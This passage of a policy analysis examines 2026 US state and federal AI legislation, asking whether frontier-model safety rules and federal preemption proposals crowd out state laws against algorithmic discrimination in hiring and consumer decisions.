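One of the seven was SB 947, McNerney's successor to SB 7. From July 2027 it will stop California employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. If software is the main basis for such a decision, a human must corroborate it and the employer must tell the worker. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports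 that the union federation sponsored the bill and CalChamber led the opposition.

On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed a law requiring gene-synthesis companies to check who their customers are and what genetic material they order (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). He did not have to reject either bill to sign the other, even though the gene-synthesis law addresses the kind of biological threat that people worry about with frontier models.

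### AB 1018's last day

Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 in a much weaker form. The new version dropped impact assessments and outside audits, and many of its duties applied only when a decision went against someone. The Orange County Business Council still opposed it because companies could face lawsuits and another set of state rules (OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026)).

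She amended it again on 28 August, three days before the session ended. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so both chambers would have had to approve it on the last day. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) shows the bill awaiting a Senate vote on 30 August. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) covers a selection of the session's successful AI bills and does not include it, so it probably failed.

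This is the best evidence from California that a crowded calendar can hurt an automated-decision bill, since legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on that last day. But most of the AI bills on Wiley's list deal with present harms, including workplace surveillance, chatbots, medical software and fake performers in advertisements. If AB 1018 missed its vote because another bill took up the time, that other bill was probably not about catastrophic risk.

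Two bills on AI audits are a possible exception. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan, who had also written the main automated-decision bills, wrote one each and campaigned for them together in June (Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). McNerney's bill sets up a way to approve organisations that assess the risks of large models, while Bauer-Kahan's creates a public registry of AI auditors. Together the bills create a voluntary system of outside review, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026).

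Newsom signed both. Bauer-Kahan might have spent the time on AB 1018 instead. But the audit bills also serve the present-harm agenda, because a registered auditor could examine a hiring tool as well as a frontier model. McNerney passed an audit bill and SB 947 in the same session.

### Rules that needed no new bill

California agencies have meanwhile regulated automated decisions under existing laws. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, explain how job-discrimination law applies to hiring software and require employers to keep relevant records for four years. CalPrivacy's rules, which start to apply in 2027, cover decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Businesses must tell people when they use automated technology for these decisions and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

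These rules cover part of what AB 1018 would have done and took up none of the legislature's floor time, but enforcing them requires staff. The Civil Rights Department had expected to ask for eight more people if AB 1018 passed, and the bill's failure removed that reason to hire them.

SB 53 could create competition for enforcement staff. The Justice Department planned to put its eight SB 53 staff in its Consumer Protection Section, which would also have handled some AB 1018 cases. The department said it could not absorb the work from either bill within its existing budget. If legislators did not fund these positions, SB 53 cases would take lawyers away from ordinary consumer protection. Staffing records showing that lawyers had been reassigned in this way would be better evidence of displacement than the two bills' voting histories.

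### New York passes its frontier bill first

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Legislators passed those changes in 2026. But Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills in five states, lists at least five New York bills on automated decisions as having failed in the same two-year session. They dealt with lending, rental housing and high-risk decisions in general, and some overlapped. One combined rules for landlords and banks that two others proposed separately.

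The broadest remaining bill was S 1169, the New York AI Act, which a witness had recommended to the state Senate in January 2026. It would address discrimination by AI and require independent audits of high-risk systems. The Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026, near the end of the session. As of 3 August, Steptoe listed no New York consumer-protection or employment bill as enacted, so S 1169 had probably stalled.

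The RAISE Act probably did not take up the time S 1169 needed in 2026, because legislators had done most of the work on that act a year earlier. It might still have hurt S 1169 if Assembly leaders felt they had already dealt with AI, and a leader citing the RAISE Act as a reason not to hold a vote would be good evidence of that. But the Senate had also passed the RAISE Act, and it evidently did not think one AI law was enough.

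### Colorado retreats without a frontier law

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' effects. The technology industry persuaded legislators to narrow the bill before they passed it, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a profile of the state's AI legislation. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. A bill to revise it failed in 2025, and legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August.

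In October 2025 Governor Jared Polis set up a group to find a replacement for the law. Its members came from consumer groups, hospitals, schools, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital firms. In March 2026 they unanimously proposed telling people when software affects an important decision and letting them correct wrong data or ask for human review. The proposal dropped the requirement that companies run programmes to prevent discrimination. Consumer groups may have accepted this because they preferred a weaker law that took effect to a stronger one that legislators kept postponing.

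A federal lawsuit also challenged the 2024 law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A court paused enforcement before the law took effect. On 14 May Polis signed SB 189, which replaced it with a law based on notice and disclosure. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and only the state attorney general can enforce it (Engine).

The lawsuit put more pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they had postponed the law months before President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws. The state has no frontier-model law, so one can't have displaced the old protections. Legislators also had time for the subject, since they returned to it in two regular sessions and a special one.

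They passed other laws against present harms in 2026. One bars health insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups of people, and another restricts AI in psychotherapy.

### Connecticut and Illinois reach different mixes

Connecticut's record does not clearly show frontier risks displacing present harms in legislation. Broad bills on high-risk AI failed there in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 the state passed SB 5, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. But Brennen notes that legislators left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits that frontier-model laws elsewhere require. SB 5 also sets rules for chatbots and young people's safety, and creates a sandbox with looser requirements for companies testing AI products.

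Governor Ned Lamont had opposed the earlier, broader bills because he feared they would drive AI companies away. That is a simpler explanation for the narrower law than legislators dropping anti-discrimination rules to make room for frontier safety, since in that case they would probably have passed more than a whistleblower clause. Protecting whistleblowers costs a frontier developer little, and most Connecticut businesses don't have to do anything.

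Illinois is a harder case. In 2026 it adopted SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws but adds yearly audits by outside firms from 2028. In the same session, at least seven Illinois bills to protect consumers from AI failed, according to Steptoe. On their own, those results could be read as frontier safety winning out over consumer protection.

However, the seven bills partly competed with one another. Four would have required businesses or professionals to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and two would have restricted prices based on personal data. None was a broad bill on hiring discrimination, because Illinois already had such a law. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, signed in 2024 and in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring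 and promotion.

Illinois protected job applicants first and regulated frontier models two years later. OpenAI, which had opposed similar frontier bills elsewhere, endorsed the Illinois one, SB 315. It described the law as "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states would in effect set a national standard. No technology company supported AB 1018 in California, so frontier bills have had industry support that broad automated-decision bills there lacked.

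### Which explanation fits more than one state?

Limited legislative time may have stopped AB 1018 from passing in 2026, but it explains little about Colorado, because a lack of time cannot easily make legislators weaken a law they have already passed.

The number of businesses a bill regulates is a better explanation, because each additional industry brings its own lobbyists. It explains why AB 1018 had so many more opponents than SB 53, and why Colorado and Connecticut ended up with narrower laws. But it doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered very few companies, and signed SB 947, which covers employers throughout California. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and the unions could offer him something he wanted, which seems to have outweighed the employers' objections.

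Cost matters mainly when a bill lacks strong support. In Colorado, three popular proposals to use AI against wildfires failed at the appropriations stage, even though they would not have regulated anyone. In 2025, California's AB 1018 passed the Senate Appropriations Committee, where legislators weigh costs, despite cost estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates may still have given opponents a good argument.

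Federal threats do not explain why frontier bills did better. The Trump administration has consistently opposed state rules on frontier models, yet New York and Illinois adopted them. The administration has also threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers too strict. If that threat worked, states with the most money at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. Brennen calculated that, including California, states with new AI laws in 2026 had an average of $874 million at stake, compared with $780 million for states without them. The lawsuit against Colorado was a more direct threat, and it concerned an anti-discrimination law the state was already preparing to replace.

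## In Congress, are state protections against present harms traded for frontier rules?

Congress could weaken state protections against present harms even if it had unlimited time and money. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. A single bill could therefore set federal rules for frontier models and, to win votes from members who want less regulation, cancel state laws on hiring software. Such a bill would displace protections against present harms in exchange for protections against frontier risks.

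### One hiring law, three possible overrides

The wording of a preemption clause determines which state laws survive. Suppose a state requires developers to test hiring software for bias before selling it, and employers to tell applicants when they use it. The state also has an older law against job discrimination that applies to any method of hiring. The table shows what would happen to each rule under three clauses that members of Congress have proposed.

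| State rule | Narrow clause: overrides rules on disclosing catastrophic risks from frontier models | Middle clause: overrides laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Broad clause: overrides all laws aimed at AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must test for bias before sale | survives | falls | falls |
| Employers must tell applicants about the software | survives | probably survives | falls |
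| Nobody may discriminate in hiring | survives | survives | survives |

The middle clause is the hardest to apply. Suppose the state also bans employers from using software that passes women at less than 80% of the men's rate. The rule applies to employers, but some might be able to comply only if the developer retrained the model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a law does as well as whom it addresses. He cites a Supreme Court ruling that a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let California regulate. But employers could also comply by dropping the software, and that option would help the state defend its rule.

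Even the broad clause would have let Massachusetts bring its student loan case, because the state relied on general consumer and anti-discrimination law. But general laws are harder to use without disclosure rules, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

### The first proposals offered nothing in return

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Bullock says the proposal would have overridden every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

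Supporters tried again that autumn to add the measure to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders left it out. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

These attempts show that many Republicans wanted to override state AI laws before anyone offered federal frontier rules in exchange. The moratorium would have blocked state frontier-model laws along with state hiring laws. Hostility to regulation threatened efforts to address both present harms and frontier risks.

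President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name.

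The order also asked White House officials to draft a bill overriding state AI laws. The draft had to exempt laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but not laws on hiring or frontier models. The exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Democrats in both chambers introduced a bill to repeal the order, but it had not advanced by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

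In its March 2026 framework for legislation, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But they could not regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House considered a matter of interstate commerce, foreign policy and national security. The older discrimination law in the example would probably survive, while the duty to test hiring software before sale would not.

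### A draft that came close to a trade

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI, made the clearest proposal for such a trade. Bullock reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, motivated her to support the bill.

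The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would set national disclosure and incident-reporting rules for frontier developers, similar to those in California's SB 53. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors. In exchange, for three years states could not make or enforce laws specifically regulating AI model development. The audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Because developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor, audits might run for only about two years.

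The draft included some measures against present harms, such as tougher penalties for fraud committed with AI, but none of its 45 sections was devoted to algorithmic discrimination.

Lawyers disagreed about how many state laws the draft would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some commentators thought it would affect only those three and similar future laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly also override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on the same subject, and a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might even override laws that protect children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

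If Bullock is right, the trade would have given supporters of state frontier-model laws federal rules that were in some ways stronger. A Colorado job applicant, however, would have lost the right to be told about hiring software and received no federal right in its place.

Consumer groups objected on these grounds. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal" that left oversight to a federal government with a poor record of passing AI protections. But some of the groups that were supposed to gain from the exchange also criticized the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed it, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint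 that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Later proposals take less from the states

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Steptoe's summary, it would block new state duties on developers only if they concern transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models. This is the narrow clause in the table above, which would leave all three of the example's hiring rules in place. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

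The two sponsors had therefore added a strong federal power and dropped most of the override. This suggests that frontier rules can be written without weakening state hiring laws, though introducing such a bill is much easier than passing it.

The Senate negotiations are harder to judge. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would override state laws on hiring software.

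On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation of models and incident reporting, but not civil-rights or child-safety laws. A law requiring bias audits of hiring software could fall into both groups, since an audit is an outside evaluation and discrimination is a civil-rights issue. Anthropic would have to specify in the bill whether such a law would be overridden.

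Most of the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from people worried about catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

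Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, on how the draft bill would change. Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Both changes would protect state frontier rules but would not help job applicants.

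Cimino also said some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about passing any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. If enough members feel that way, supporters of frontier rules will have to give up something to win their votes. Anthropic has an interest in which rules it faces, so his account is not neutral, but it fits how Obernolte and Trahan reached their June draft.

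### How far the federal bills have got

The table gives the latest recorded status of the main bills and drafts. Statuses without a date come from Steptoe's August tracker.

| Bill or draft | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Ban publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent | law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | passed the Senate, January 2026 |
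| KIDS Act | Protect children online, including from chatbots | passed the House, June 2026 |
| Bill to put CAISI into law | Give the testing centre a permanent legal basis | approved by a House committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Regulate frontier developers | introduced in July 2026, still pending in October |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Ban algorithmic discrimination and let victims sue | introduced |
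| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Require companies to assess automated decision systems | introduced |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Limit automated decisions about workers | introduced |
| Great American AI Act | Combine frontier rules with a broad override | discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate frontier bill | Let the government block unsafe models | in negotiation, no text in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Set frontier rules and override some state laws | draft, with a rewrite promised in October 2026 |

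Both the broad discrimination bills and the bills that regulate frontier developers have done badly in Congress. Like the states, Congress has made more progress on sexual images and children's safety. Cruz cancelled a meeting at which his committee would have voted on bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. If that delayed frontier rules, work on a present harm took legislative time from work on catastrophic risk.

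Party politics explains the discrimination bills' failure better than competition from frontier bills does. Steptoe lists only Democrats as sponsors of the three bills in the table, and Republicans control both chambers. A fourth bill, which would require civil-rights offices at federal agencies that use or oversee important algorithms, also has only Democratic sponsors. Democrats first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, before the current argument about frontier models, and could not pass it even when they controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022.

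The bill to put CAISI into law has made more progress. Roll Call reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, leaving the centre's budget to be decided later. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Preemption was in Obernolte's separate draft with Trahan, so committee members could support a permanent testing centre without voting to override state laws. The committee has no authority over job discrimination, so its vote took no time from the discrimination bills.

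The administration has also acted on frontier risk without a bargain in Congress. Bullock describes an executive order that set up voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities before release. In June the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock thinks Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper law. Still, these measures show that frontier oversight can grow without cancelling state protections.

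### Does preemption divide the two camps?

Groups from both camps opposed the 2025 moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, which are known for their work on frontier risk, campaigned against it, as did Public Citizen, labour unions and 40 state attorneys general. In the fight over the defence bill, ARI used money from safety-focused donors to support state AI laws. People worried about catastrophe would have had less reason to spend money defending state regulation if they saw it mainly as something to trade away.

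Their cooperation was partly self-interested, because the moratorium threatened their own state laws too. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted, and the laws he listed as threatened include several on present harms. But he worried most about losing the laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous.

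A narrower clause could end the alliance. Bullock predicts that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the Great American AI Act, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly replaced only state frontier-model laws. He expects the same of some other opponents, including child-safety advocates. That version would leave state hiring laws in place. But if Congress later tried to override them, defenders of the hiring laws might have fewer allies, because the frontier groups would already have their federal law.

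Discrimination laws would be especially vulnerable in that second fight. The president's order exempted child safety, which is popular in both parties, and criticised Colorado's discrimination law. Bullock also warns that overriding child-safety laws would anger powerful groups of voters. Negotiators would probably give up state rules on hiring more readily than rules on chatbots and children. Anthropic's draft, which also exempts civil-rights laws, shows that this concession isn't necessary.

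A broad bargain would displace protections against present harms only if those protections would have survived without the frontier rules. In 2025 the override failed when its supporters offered nothing in exchange. If a similar override passed because frontier rules won the votes of lawmakers like Trahan, the bargain would have displaced state laws against present harms. If Republicans had enough votes to pass the override anyway, the frontier rules would not have caused the loss, and might even be the only concession opponents got.

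The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where members can renegotiate the preemption clause.
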